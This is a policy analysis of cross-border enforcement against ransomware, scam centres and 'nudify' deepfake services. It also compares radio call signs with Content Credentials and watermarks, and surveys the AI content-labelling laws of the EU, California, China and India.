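Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money to unlock them. In May 2021 the DarkSide group, which American officials believed to be based in Russia, launched a ransomware attack on the company that runs the Colonial Pipeline, a main source of fuel for the American east coast. The company shut the pipeline for days and paid about $4.4 million in bitcoin, most of which American investigators later recovered.

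Russia is able to arrest cybercriminals on its territory. Its constitution forbids it to extradite its citizens, but it could try them at home. Many ransomware programs check a computer's language settings and stop if they find Russian, which suggests that their developers expect trouble only if they harm people nearby. In January 2022 Russia's security service, the FSB, detained 14 alleged members of the REvil group and said it was acting on information from the United States. Six weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and cooperation collapsed. Russian courts convicted eight of the men, mainly over stolen payment card data, and released four in June 2025 because they had already spent years in custody.

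At least one group had closer ties to the state. When the United States sanctioned Evil Corp in 2019, it said the group's leader, Maksim Yakubets, also worked for the FSB. British investigators later said that Russian intelligence had asked the group to carry out attacks on NATO countries.

Western governments have relied partly on waiting for suspects to travel. In 2024 Israel arrested Rostislav Panev, an alleged developer for LockBit, a group that American prosecutors say extorted at least $500 million. Israel extradited him to the United States the next year. LockBit's alleged leader, Dmitry Khoroshev, stayed in Russia and remains free.

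The other measure is to cut the groups off from money and services. Sanctions on a group make it legally risky for victims to pay it. In 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia also sanctioned Zservers, a Russian company that rented servers to LockBit. But Evil Corp responded to sanctions by renaming its programs so victims would not know whom they were paying. After police in several countries took down the Moscow cryptocurrency exchange Garantex in March 2025, a near-copy called Grinex opened within weeks.

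Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that ransom payments fell from about $1.25 billion in 2023 to about $814 million in 2024. Police had disrupted the ransomware group LockBit early in 2024, and more victims were refusing to pay. Ransomware became less profitable even though the state that sheltered it did nothing to stop it.

### The scam centres of Cambodia and Myanmar

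Scam centres are workplaces where people defraud strangers online, usually by starting a romance or friendship and then proposing an investment. Some are in a flat or a prison cell, and others are in a guarded compound the size of a small town. Many are staffed by people who were lured with false job offers and are held by force.

Victims in East Asia, Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand lost between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion to online scams in 2025, compared with $18 billion to $37 billion in 2023, according to UNODC estimates in the South China Morning Post's *Asia-Pacific cyberscam victims lost up to US$114 billion last year* (2026). These totals are rough and include scams run from other countries.

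Deepfakes help the scammers when a target asks for a video call to check who they are. In October 2024 Hong Kong police broke up a gang that had used face-swapping software to pose as attractive women and had taken about $46 million. It is unclear how common this is. JURIST's *UN says Asia cybercrime syndicates expanding global reach with tech-fueled scams* cites a 600% rise in deepfake content tied to fraud in early 2024, but the figure seems to count mentions of deepfakes in criminals' channels, not deepfakes made. Le found an October 2026 advertisement offering $4,000 to $5,000 a month for a model to work night shifts in Pakistan, and the same recruiter wanted a "real model" in Vietnam. Operators offering that much evidently do not think software can replace human models yet.

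#### The Cambodian crackdown

In October 2025 the United States and Britain sanctioned the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate. American prosecutors charged its chairman, Chen Zhi, with running scam compounds that used forced labour, and moved to confiscate about $15 billion in bitcoin. The company denied wrongdoing. Cambodia arrested Chen in January 2026 and sent him to China.

Cambodia began a wider crackdown in July 2025. By the end of October 2026 it had raided 972 locations, deported 23,760 foreigners, charged and detained 5,032 suspects, revoked 18 casino licences and frozen more than $300 million in bank accounts, according to Xinhua's *972 sites raided, 23,760 foreigners deported in Cambodia's anti-scam operations* (2026).

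In August the government had declared that no scam compounds remained. It had then counted just over 700 closed sites, so if the two counts measure the same thing, police found more than 200 others in the next two months. CNA's *Cambodia to target scam 'masterminds' as critics question crackdown's effectiveness* (2026) reported that the government has never published a full list of the places it raided. Mark Taylor, a former American aid official in Cambodia, told Le that the authorities had arrested forced workers while sparing most of the bosses. Chen's arrest shows that they can arrest a boss when two large powers want him.

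#### Myanmar

In May 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned the Karen National Army, an armed group on Myanmar's border with Thailand, saying it had leased land to scam operators and sold them electricity and security. Thailand had cut off electricity, fuel and internet connections to several border towns that February. Residents lost power too, and the operators turned to generators and Starlink satellite terminals. But under pressure from Thailand and China, militias released some 7,000 people from the compounds over the following weeks. In October 2025 SpaceX said it had disabled more than 2,500 Starlink terminals near suspected scam centres, and Myanmar's army raided KK Park, one of the largest compounds, and began to demolish it.

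Tearing down the buildings did not remove the scammers, the Thai news site Prachatai reported in 2026. By then, it said, governments in the region had moved from arresting workers to prosecuting the alleged financiers. In September 2025, a Chinese court sentenced eleven members of one family network from northern Myanmar to death.

### When cutting off supply works

The ships, the ransomware groups and the scam centres all depended on people in countries that were willing to act. Whether it pays to go after those people depends on the operator's profit. Suppose an operator earns *R* a month and spends *C*. Cutting off a supplier leaves the operator with only a share *k* of the income and adds a cost *s* for a substitute. An operator who wants money will stop when

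*kR* < *C* + *s*

Suppose a "nudify" service has 10,000 customers who each pay $10 a month, so its monthly revenue, *R*, is $100,000, and its monthly costs are $40,000. Card companies then refuse to handle its payments, and it spends another $5,000 a month on accepting cryptocurrency. The service now loses money if fewer than 45% of its customers will pay that way. Many casual users would not bother, so the card companies' refusal might well close it.

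If cheaper software cut costs to $5,000, the service would survive with just over 10% of its customers. Cheap technology therefore makes cutting off supply less effective. A Vietnamese investigator told Le that a 15-person scam operation could start for less than $4,000, because sellers on Telegram provide scripts, stolen data and money laundering.

The formula also implies that the method is useless if the substitute is nearly as good as the original, because *k* then stays close to one and *s* close to zero. This happens whenever one willing supplier remains, as Spain did for Caroline. If the operator does not want money, there may be no income to reduce.

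| Operator | What the operator needs from outside | Usual substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcasting ship | Fuel, food, advertisers | A port in a country outside the agreement |
| Ransomware group | Ransoms, servers, cryptocurrency exchanges | New names and new exchanges |
| Scam centre | Workers, internet access, money launderers, victims | Smaller premises in another country |
| Commercial "nudify" service | Payments, hosting, app stores, advertising | Shell companies, cryptocurrency, new web addresses |
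| Person running a downloaded model | One download | None needed |

*UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy* (Koroleva, 2026) describes UNODC's finding that fraud, trafficking and smuggling syndicates now use the same financial and operational infrastructure. This makes them more exposed, because a government that closes one money-laundering network may hurt several kinds of crime at once.

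### Displacement

Scam operators have moved from Cambodia to Vietnam, Timor-Leste, Nigeria and elsewhere. In October police in the Vietnamese province of Thanh Hoa charged 88 foreigners and one Vietnamese who had run romance scams from a rented hotel since June, with equipment brought from Cambodia. The group avoided Vietnamese staff and victims, much as Russian ransomware avoids Russian computers. A UNODC official warned in April 2025 that the gangs were expanding abroad partly to protect themselves against disruption.

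Critics conclude that crackdowns only spread the problem. The loss figures can't show whether they are right, because the 2025 estimate covers barely six months of the Cambodian campaign. The Thanh Hoa case suggests otherwise. Police estimate that the group took nearly $2 million, a modest sum for almost ninety people over several months, and Vietnam arrested them within half a year. Gangs that leave a place where officials protect them may face less accommodating police in the next country. They may also move to countries that have never dealt with them, where the treaties' training and shared procedures could matter more than they did in Cambodia. The Budapest parties have been slow to take this up. In June 2026 their committee merely noted a proposal to put scam centres on its next agenda.

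The crackdown also left thousands of scam workers, many of them trafficked, without papers, money or a way home, and Le reports that recruiters are now offering them their old jobs.

### "Nudify" services and the EU ban

A commercial "nudify" service is much more like a pirate radio ship than a ransomware group, because it needs ordinary customers and suppliers. In 2025 the online publication Indicator examined 85 such sites and found that 62 used hosting or related services from Amazon or Cloudflare. It estimated that the 85 sites together might earn up to $36 million a year. Operators do try to hide. The Guardian found that ClothOff, the app used in Almendralejo, took payments through an apparently fake design business registered in London. But even a disguised payment route needs a real bank or card company, which can close it.

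Since 2 December 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has banned companies from putting an AI system on the EU market if its purpose is to make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The ban also covers systems built for other purposes if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from them without significant technical modification, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate precautions. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

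The ban is narrower than the word "nudification" suggests. It excludes realistic pictures of partly undressed people whose intimate parts do not show, so many of the Grok images of women in swimwear would have been lawful under it. It also excludes cartoons and people who do not exist, unless the material shows child abuse. In Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*, digital rights advocate Belén Luna Sanz objects that requiring victims to be identifiable raises the threshold for them. But a typical nudified photograph keeps the woman's face, so she should usually be identifiable.

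According to the same article, the rules would bar users from intentionally creating such content. That is true of businesses, but the AI Act exempts personal use, so whether a man may make a fake nude from a colleague's photograph for his own amusement is still a matter for national criminal law.

Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, quotes Michael McNamara, one of the lawmakers who led the work, as saying that the EU is now "stopping it at source". That will be true of companies with something to lose in Europe, but an anonymous operator abroad can ignore the AI Act's fines. Much therefore depends on intermediaries. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission used a different law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services, according to the European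 Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Digital Services Act does not cover card companies.

The 1965 agreement was more thorough on this point, because it named the helpers and made each liable for knowing assistance. A similar rule for "nudify" services would cover a payment company, advertising agency or hosting company that keeps serving one after a regulator has identified it. Requiring knowledge would protect a company that had no reason to suspect its customer, as the British declaration protected the seller of cigarettes. Several states would have to adopt the rule together, or the operators would move to suppliers in a country that had not.

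### Models that run at home

Some image generators are free to download. Once downloaded to a computer with a good graphics card, they work without an account, a payment or an internet connection. No host can shut down that copy, and the developer can't withdraw it.

Regulators can still act on the sites that distribute the models. In 2025, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute counted nearly 35,000 variants adapted to imitate particular people, overwhelmingly women. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times. Many were on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies, but its card processor dropped it anyway, which also affected the artists and hobbyists who used the site lawfully. Payment companies have little reason to separate lawful customers from unlawful ones when dropping them all is cheaper,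 and the customers they drop usually cannot appeal.

Developers can also remove nude pictures from a model's training data before releasing it. Stability AI did this with Stable Diffusion 2.0 in 2022. Users complained, many kept the older version, and others made add-ons to restore what the company had removed. This precaution limits what a new model can do but has no effect on models already in circulation.

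AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) warned that the EU ban could overreach by making careful open-source developers liable for what others do with their models. The final text partly addresses this. A provider must correct reported misuse only as far as is reasonable given how it released the system, and the ban does not apply where users need significant technical modification to produce the material. Whether installing a small add-on counts as significant is unclear. The Commission's draft guidelines are open for comment until 8 January 2027. A strict answer in the final version could discourage lawful releases without removing any existing copies.

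For these reasons, measures against supply will mostly stop people who would not install a model themselves, which is probably a large group. The children in Almendralejo used an app on Telegram because it was easy, and few of them would have set up an image generator at home. People who do install a model often know the victim as a classmate, a colleague or a former partner, so the police may find them without help from abroad. Almost none of these measures will reach a stranger in another country who runs a model at home and posts through an anonymous account, unless someone can trace the image to him.

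## Identifying the source: call signs, Content Credentials and watermarks

Tracing a deepfake to someone abroad is difficult partly because the file doesn't have to show where it came from. Radio regulators have an easier task because the radio treaty requires lawful stations to identify themselves.

### What a lawful transmitter must do

A lawful transmitter has a licence from its government and, in most services that could disturb other countries, a call sign, which is a short code of letters and digits that the station sends out to identify itself. Article 19 of the Radio Regulations, reproduced in ITU's *CHAPTER V Administrative provisions*, allots each country its own series. The government assigns call signs from that series to its stations, and the ITU's Secretary-General makes sure that no two stations have the same one. The first one or two characters show the country, such as F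 for France and K, N or W for the United States. If a Chilean engineer hears an unwanted station with a call sign beginning with F, she knows from that letter alone to write to the French government.

Stations that identify themselves must do so at least once an hour. If a station sends no identification but could cause harmful interference abroad, its government must make sure others can identify it in another way. For mobile phone networks, a database that links each number to its user is enough. False or misleading identification is forbidden. States may set their own rules for defence stations, though they should use recognisable call signs "as far as possible".

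Radio beacons that guide ships and aircraft transmit an identification signal. Operators remove this signal from a faulty beacon to warn navigators not to rely on it. The warning works only because every properly working beacon identifies itself.

### Content Credentials, step by step

Content Credentials are the closest equivalent to call signs for pictures and recordings. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include technology companies and news organisations.

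When a camera, editing program or image generator produces a file, it first assembles a manifest. This is a small package of statements about the file, such as its creation time, the tool used, any edits and any use of AI.

The software then computes a hash of the picture, a short number that serves as its fingerprint. With SHA-256, a common method, the hash has 256 binary digits, and changing a single pixel produces a completely different one. The chance that an altered picture has the same hash by accident is practically zero (1 in 2²⁵⁶). The manifest includes the hash, so nobody can move the manifest to another picture unnoticed.

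Next, the software signs the manifest with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly these statements. But a forger can make keys too, so a company called a certificate authority issues a certificate that connects the public key to a named product or organisation.

Finally, the checker needs to know which certificate authorities to trust. The C2PA publishes a trust list of these authorities, and says a product must pass a security evaluation before one of them will issue it a certificate. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* describes a second list, of services that add a signed time-stamp to the manifest. The time-stamp lets a checker confirm years later that the certificate was valid at the time of signing.

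docs.rs' *Enum ValidationState*, which documents a program for checking credentials, gives three possible results. A manifest is "valid" if it is properly formed and the cryptographic checks succeed. It is "trusted" if its certificate also leads back to an accepted authority. Otherwise it is "invalid". A merely valid result shows little, because anyone can issue a certificate to himself.

A viewer who sees a trusted result can conclude that a particular product signed the file and that nobody has changed the file or the statements since. She can't conclude that the scene is real, because a camera will sign a photograph of a staged event or of a screen. C2PA says its specification deliberately avoids judging whether provenance data is "good" or "bad". The signing product can also be faulty. In 2025 a photographer found that he could make a Nikon camera sign a picture it had not taken, and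 Nikon suspended its service and revoked the certificates.

The signature also normally identifies a product rather than a person. A creator can add a name in a signed statement, which CAWG's *Identity Assertion* treats as independent of the product's signature.

A missing manifest gives the viewer no information, because credentials are optional and screenshots and most uploads remove them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes credentials as "evidence of provenance when present and silent when absent".

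### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the picture, so it can remain after the metadata is removed. Some watermarks are visible, like the small ghost that Snapchat puts on its AI images. Others, such as Google's SynthID, are patterns of tiny changes that people can't see but software can find.

A simple scheme shows how an invisible watermark can withstand cropping. Suppose the generator picks 10,000 points in a picture and nudges each one slightly lighter or darker, following a secret pattern. In an ordinary photograph, about half the points will match the pattern by chance. In a watermarked one, perhaps 60% will. The detector measures how far the match is from chance in standard deviations:

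*z* = 2(*a* − 0.5)√*N*

Here *a* is the share of points that match and *N* is the number of points. The full picture scores 20. Cropping away half of it leaves 5,000 points and a score of about 14, provided the detector can line up the pattern again. A threshold of 6 would wrongly flag about one ordinary photograph in a billion. If heavy editing reduces the match to 51%, the full picture scores 2, and the detector can no longer tell it from an ordinary photograph. Commercial watermarks are more sophisticated, but they also weaken as people alter the picture more. A determined person may remove one, or put one on a genuine photograph to discredit it.

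Each company's checker also tends to recognise only watermarks from that company's own tools. Lead Stories (2026) reported that OpenAI has started to use SynthID, but that Google's Gemini recognises only content made with Google's tools, so a ChatGPT picture has to go to OpenAI's separate checker. A viewer who doesn't know which generator made a picture may have to try several checkers.

Content Credentials and watermarks can support each other. According to *SSL at the CAI OTS Forum 2026* (2026), since version 2.2 of the standard, a watermark can lead a checker to a copy of the manifest in an online store, even if someone has stripped the original from the file.

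### One picture, three countries

A man in Brazil uses an American company's image generator to make a realistic picture of a collapsed bridge in Portugal. The file he downloads has a signed manifest, an invisible watermark and a small company logo in the corner.

He crops the picture to make the damage look worse, which removes the logo. If his editing program supports Content Credentials, it should sign a new manifest when he exports the file, with a hash of the cropped picture and the original manifest as history. Otherwise, the program will probably discard the manifest or leave the old one, whose hash no longer matches the picture. If he takes a screenshot instead, the manifest is lost. The watermark probably remains in all three cases.

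He then posts the picture on a platform run from Ireland. The platform may read the manifest or the watermark and add a label, but it usually makes its own copy and drops the metadata. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, posted AI-made files on four platforms and then downloaded them. Most of the original signals were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own checkers could read.

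If a woman in Lisbon sees the picture without a platform label, she can download the file and try the companies' checkers. If she picks the right one, she learns that the picture is AI-generated, but not who made it. The Portuguese police could ask the American company which account requested the picture, but they would have to use the evidence procedures described earlier, and the company would need to have kept a record.

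### How often platforms show a label

In October 2025 the online publication Indicator reported on 516 AI-made images and videos that it had posted on five platforms. Only 169, or 33%, received a correct label. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. The results depended on the generator, the platform and the device used for uploading. Meta did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to pictures from its meta.ai site, although it sits on the C2PA's steering committee.

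Rijsbosch and colleagues ran a broader test on 21 September 2026. They made 17 realistic images and videos with ten popular AI tools, confirmed that 15 of them carried machine-readable signals, and uploaded them with standard settings. A day later, 36 of the 59 uploads had a label.

| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 | 14 of 17 |
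| LinkedIn | 67% | Not in the test |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not in the test |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 |
| X | Not in the test | 7 of 17 |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 |

Instagram seems to have improved a great deal, though the tests used different tools and the second was small. Some of its labels appear only in the post's description, which takes a click or two to open. In March, YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models, according to IPTC (2026), an industry body that sets standards for news media. But in September, YouTube did not label the one OpenAI video in the test, and TikTok labelled neither of the two OpenAI files.

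These were easy cases, because nobody had tried to remove the signals. Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 public posts and examined 500 of them by hand. Among posts found by searching for words such as "war", "flood" and "trump", they identified 43 deepfakes, of which only 14 (33%) had a platform label. They counted a post as AI-made only if it showed clear signs, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. The gap between 61% and 33% suggests that many people who post deepfakes on sensitive subjects remove the signals or use tools that don't add them, though the second sample is small.

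The companies' public checkers are also incomplete, although new Californian and EU rules require AI companies to make their output detectable. In August 2026 Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked at 13 companies. Seven appeared to have no public checker, and only one of the other six had a checker that recognised all the company's own images.

### What an unlabelled picture proves

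A missing label is only weak evidence that a picture is genuine. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 realistic pictures in a feed are AI-made and platforms label 61% of them. The 39 unlabelled AI pictures are mixed with 900 genuine ones, so an unlabelled picture has about a 4% chance of being AI-made, compared with 10% before the viewer checked for a label. If platforms label only 33%, the chance is 7%. If the maker used a tool that adds no signals, the missing label is no evidence either way.

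*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that checkers could deter people from removing metadata only by treating its absence as suspicious. Genuine pictures would then need credentials too. If 90% of 900 genuine pictures had them, and people had stripped every signal from 100 AI pictures, an unlabelled picture would have a 53% chance of being AI-made. A missing signal would be evidence, as it is for a radio beacon, but 90 genuine pictures would also look doubtful. Some would come from people with old phones, and others from people who had removed the credentials for their own safety.

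Radio regulators don't need to infer anything from a missing call sign, because monitoring stations can take bearings on the transmitter. The nearest equivalent for a picture is software that looks for traces of AI in the image itself. *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (The New York Times, 2026) found that such detectors recognised real images better than fakes, and that most missed AI alterations to real photographs. Even a correct result would not show who made the picture or where.

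A call sign identifies a licensee, whom a government can order off the air. A Content Credential on an AI picture usually identifies the company that runs the generator, not the person who used it. This helps governments regulate generators but does little to help them find a fraudster.

Generator companies could keep records that link each picture to an account, much as mobile phone networks do for calls. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) points out that these records are a privacy risk, that companies in other jurisdictions have to cooperate, and that no records exist when someone runs an open model at home. Among users of commercial apps, however, account records would probably identify more offenders than any label.

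### Who should control the trust list

Whoever runs a trust list decides whose signatures count. The C2PA's first list was unofficial and maintained internally (C2PA, 2025). The C2PA stopped adding to it on 1 January 2026 and now decides whom to trust through a formal programme that evaluates products. Old signatures remain valid under the old list, but checkers that use both lists must show the difference.

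The industry has the expertise to do this work, and web browsers have long relied on similar lists to recognise secure websites. Removal from such a list can be a severe penalty. In 2011 hackers obtained false certificates from the Dutch company DigiNotar, and someone used them to spy on people in Iran. Browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt within weeks. But the companies behind the C2PA also sell generators, cameras and editing software. They could set security requirements that large firms meet easily and a small open-source project can't afford.

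Governments could run the lists instead, as they run the system of call signs. But a call sign doesn't affect whether listeners believe a broadcast. If viewers learn to distrust pictures without a trusted signature, a government can make a critical newspaper's genuine photographs look fake by refusing it a certificate. In 2019 Kazakhstan told its citizens to install a government certificate that would have let officials read their encrypted web traffic. Google, Apple and Mozilla were able to block it in their browsers because they controlled their own lists.

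Separate lists for separate purposes would spread this power. IPTC already keeps one for news publishers, including the BBC, Deutsche Welle and AFP. It verifies each organisation's identity and makes no judgement about its editorial position. Checking that a product is secure is a different task from checking who a publisher is, so the same body need not run both lists. Any operator should also publish its reasons for refusing or removing a signer and allow independent appeals. This matters most for small news outlets and developers, who can't easily attract attention when a list leaves them out.

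### Anonymous speakers and witnesses

Radio law allows almost no anonymity, since a lawful broadcaster has to be known to its government. States made an exception only for their own armed forces. People who film abuses by soldiers or police need to be able to publish without their government knowing who they are.

WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, published in July 2026, sets out seven fictional scenarios in which credentials expose people. Around thirty experts reviewed the report, according to WITNESS (2026). Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* retells several of the scenarios. In one, a documentary maker enters her name when she installs editing software. By default, the software attaches her name to every file she exports, including a clip of a labour dispute that she sends anonymously to a press freedom group.

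In another scenario, a human rights organisation removes its identity from footage of war crimes, but the manifest still shows which editing tool it used. The organisation has published other videos under its own name with the same tool, and so few people in the region use it that the hostile government can work out who made the footage.

WITNESS also warns that checking a picture can leave a trace if the viewer's device contacts a server that records who asked about which file. C2PA time-stamps reduce this risk because a checker doesn't need to ask online whether a certificate has been revoked. But making the time-stamp requires sending a hash of the file to an outside service. Fetching a manifest that has been stripped from a file also creates a record at the online store that holds it.

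The C2PA's *Initial Adoption Assessment* lists surveillance among the possible harms, and an earlier version of its specification said that creators "always have control" over whether to include provenance data. The documentary maker had that control in theory, but it was in a settings panel she never opened. Software makers could fix her problem by leaving names out unless the user adds them.

It is harder to hide the signer while still proving that the signature is trustworthy. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, compares four ways to do it:

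- A signer can issue a certificate to herself under a pseudonym. This works with the current standard and suits an artist who wants a recognisable but secret identity. It can't prove that she belongs to a news agency, say.
- A device can use a new certificate for every picture, as Google's Pixel 10 phone does. Viewers can't tell that two pictures came from the same person, but the authority that issued the certificates still can, and a court could order it to reveal what it knows.
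- A newer type of signature lets the signer prove selected facts, such as membership of a news agency, without letting even the issuer recognise her. The standard does not yet support it.
- A "zero-knowledge proof" can replace the signature on a finished file. It shows that a trusted authority issued a valid certificate and that the picture is unaltered, without revealing the certificate. Paquin has built a prototype, but existing checkers can't read the result.

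The last two options would protect a photographer even from her own agency, which could not find her name and so could not reveal it. They would not help the organisation that was identified through its editing tool, unless it also removed the tool's name and any other revealing details.

Until such methods are in use, a witness in danger may have to remove all the credentials from her footage. It then looks like any other unlabelled video, and officials can dismiss it as AI-made. WITNESS already sees governments do this to genuine footage. The risk would grow if platforms or courts treated missing credentials as a sign of forgery.

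Labelling AI-made content need not create this problem, because a "made with AI" label is useful without anyone's name. The danger comes mainly from tools that add personal details by default and from laws that demand them. WITNESS notes that a government could require journalists to register before their work can carry credentials, without changing the technical standard. A law that requires AI generators to mark their output but forbids them to include the user's identity would give viewers most of the benefit. Police who needed a name could still ask the company that runs the generator for the account record, under whatever safeguards apply to other evidence.

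## National labelling laws and whether they can work together

AI companies used to decide for themselves whether to mark what their tools produced. The EU, California, China and India now require marks, but their laws differ on who has to act and what kind of mark counts.

### The European Union and California

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide AI generators must mark the output so that software can identify it as AI-generated, and businesses and public bodies that publish deepfakes must tell viewers. A 2026 amendment gave companies whose generators were already on the market until 2 December to add the marks, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

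The Act requires marking methods to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, but it doesn't name a format. A voluntary code of practice published in June gives the detail. Providers who sign it promise to use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, to keep marks already in files that users upload for editing, and to offer the public a free way to check for marks. IPTC (2026) points out that only C2PA's technology fits the code's description of signed metadata, and that no existing method meets all four of the Act's criteria.

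About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, according to the European Commission. MLex's *Meta and Google join nearly 200 organizations* (2026) reports that they include Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. A company that does not sign must persuade national regulators that its own method is adequate, so most companies have good reason to use the method in the code.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as Article 50, and legislators rewrote it within two months. The new version, in force since 30 September, covers any generator that people in the state can use. The old version covered only generators with more than a million monthly users, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). Each image, video or recording must carry a hidden mark that gives the company's name, the system and its version,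 the time, a unique identifier, and whether AI created or altered the content. The text, published by CalMatters (2026), requires the mark to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", a standard that ordinary metadata does not meet.

California no longer requires companies to offer users a visible label. The law's author, Senator Josh Becker, argued that visible labels imply that unlabelled content is authentic, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026). His worry is reasonable while platforms miss so many AI-made files. But a hidden mark helps only people who check it or whose platform checks it for them. From January 2027, platforms with more than two million monthly users must look for hidden marks that follow widely adopted specifications. The new version of the law also requires generators to use marks compatible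 with industry standards, because platforms might otherwise ignore them.

European and Californian officials were in contact while they worked on their rules. In a press release from Senator Josh Becker's office, *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the academics who chaired the drafting of the EU code's marking rules called the two sets "aligned" and said the Californian law had helped shape theirs. They were unlikely to say otherwise in that press release, but company practice supports them. To comply with the EU code, OpenAI combines C2PA metadata with Google's SynthID watermark, according to the law firm Bristows. If the metadata includes the details California requires, the same file should satisfy both laws.

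### China and India

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) took effect on 1 September 2025 and covers almost everyone who handles a file. It requires both a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata, in a format set by a mandatory national standard. A video must show the visible label at the start for at least two seconds. An audio label can be spoken or a rhythm of short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI".

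Chinese platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden label and tell viewers what they find. If a file has no label but shows signs of AI, the platform must mark it as suspected AI content. The platform must also write its own name and a content number into the metadata. Users must declare AI-made content when they post it, and app stores must ask developers whether their apps generate it, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2025). Nobody may maliciously remove, forge or hide a label, or supply tools to do this (Rahmat Lim, *China further regulates AI-generated content*, 2025). Caixin Global (2025) reported that large companies such as DeepSeek, Douyin and Xiaohongshu had introduced labels or detection tools.

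India's rules have applied since 20 February 2026, ten days after the government announced them. They cover realistic synthetic audio and video, and require the services where people make or share it to label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata identifying the computer system that produced it, according to Bar and Bench, an Indian legal news site. Large social media platforms must also ask users whether a post is synthetic and verify the answer, as Nishith Desai Associates (2026), a law firm, explains. Verification is difficult because a platform that cannot read a foreign mark must rely on detection software, which misses many fakes.

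| | EU | California | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must act** | Generator companies; businesses and public bodies that publish deepfakes | Generator companies; large platforms and model-hosting sites from 2027; camera makers from 2028 | Generator companies, platforms, app stores and users | Services for making or sharing synthetic media; users of large platforms |
| **Mark** | Hidden on AI output, visible on deepfakes | Hidden | Visible and hidden | Visible and hidden |
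| **Format** | None in the Act; signed metadata and a watermark under the code | Any that works with recognised industry standards | National standard GB 45438-2025 | None named |
| **Main exceptions** | Personal use; standard editing; lighter disclosure for art and satire | Minor edits; video games without user-made content; assistive technology until 2029 | A user who accepts the duty to label may get a copy without the visible mark | Routine good-faith editing, translation and accessibility work |
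| **Penalty** | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $5,000 per violation per day | Set by other existing laws | Possible loss of immunity for users' content |

California's penalty looks small for a large company, since a single violation that lasted all year would cost about $1.8 million. It could become much larger if courts count every unmarked image as a separate violation. India's penalty could be the most serious for a platform, because a company that loses its immunity can be held responsible for what its users post.

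### A video from Chengdu to Hamburg

Suppose a student in Chengdu uses a Chinese app to make a realistic video of a flooded underground station in Hamburg. The app labels the opening seconds "AI-generated", written in Chinese characters and the letters "AI". It also adds a metadata field called "AIGC", which contains a code for the company and a number for the video. Chinese law requires the visible label to remain when she downloads the file.

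She sends the video to a cousin in Hamburg, who trims off the opening, including the visible label, and posts the rest on a platform run from Ireland. The platform will probably look for C2PA metadata and the watermarks it can detect, find neither, and drop the Chinese field when it makes its own copy. People in Hamburg then see the flood video without a label.

Possibly nobody has broken European law. The cousin posted the video in a personal capacity, and Article 50 of the AI Act does not require platforms to read marks. The EU's Digital Services Act lists labelling deepfakes among the measures that very large platforms can take to reduce risks, but it doesn't require them to read a Chinese metadata field. If the app is not on sale in Europe, the AI Act may not apply to the company at all. If the app is on sale there, the Chinese metadata would probably not be enough, since anyone can remove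 it, and the company would have to convince a regulator that the app didn't need a watermark.

The standard is public, so a European platform could add software to read the Chinese field without much trouble. But the field is hard to trust because it is ordinary text, and someone could add it to a genuine video of a flood to make the video look fake. The standard reserves space for security data, but companies don't have to use it. A C2PA signature prevents this kind of forgery, provided the checker trusts the signer.

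A European video also runs into problems on a Chinese platform. The platform has to look for the Chinese label, so it may overlook valid Content Credentials and rely on the uploader's declaration or its own detector. If it concludes that the video is AI-made, it must add its own details to the metadata, which changes the file and causes European checkers to report the Content Credentials as invalid. The platform could avoid this by signing a new manifest, but European checkers would accept it only if the platform had a certificate from an authority on their trust list.

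Generator companies can solve part of the problem by putting both marks in one file, as long as they write the Chinese field before signing. Some companies already have a reason to learn both systems. ByteDance, for example, owns Douyin, which follows the Chinese rules, and controls TikTok in most other countries. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026).

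### Standards bodies

C2PA has taken its specification to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), as number 22144. ISO's members are national standards bodies, including China's, so governments can adopt an ISO text more easily than one written by a group of mostly American companies. An ISO text could also settle a legal doubt in California, where platforms only have to read marks that follow specifications from "an established standards-setting body". ISO plainly qualifies as one, but an industry coalition may not.

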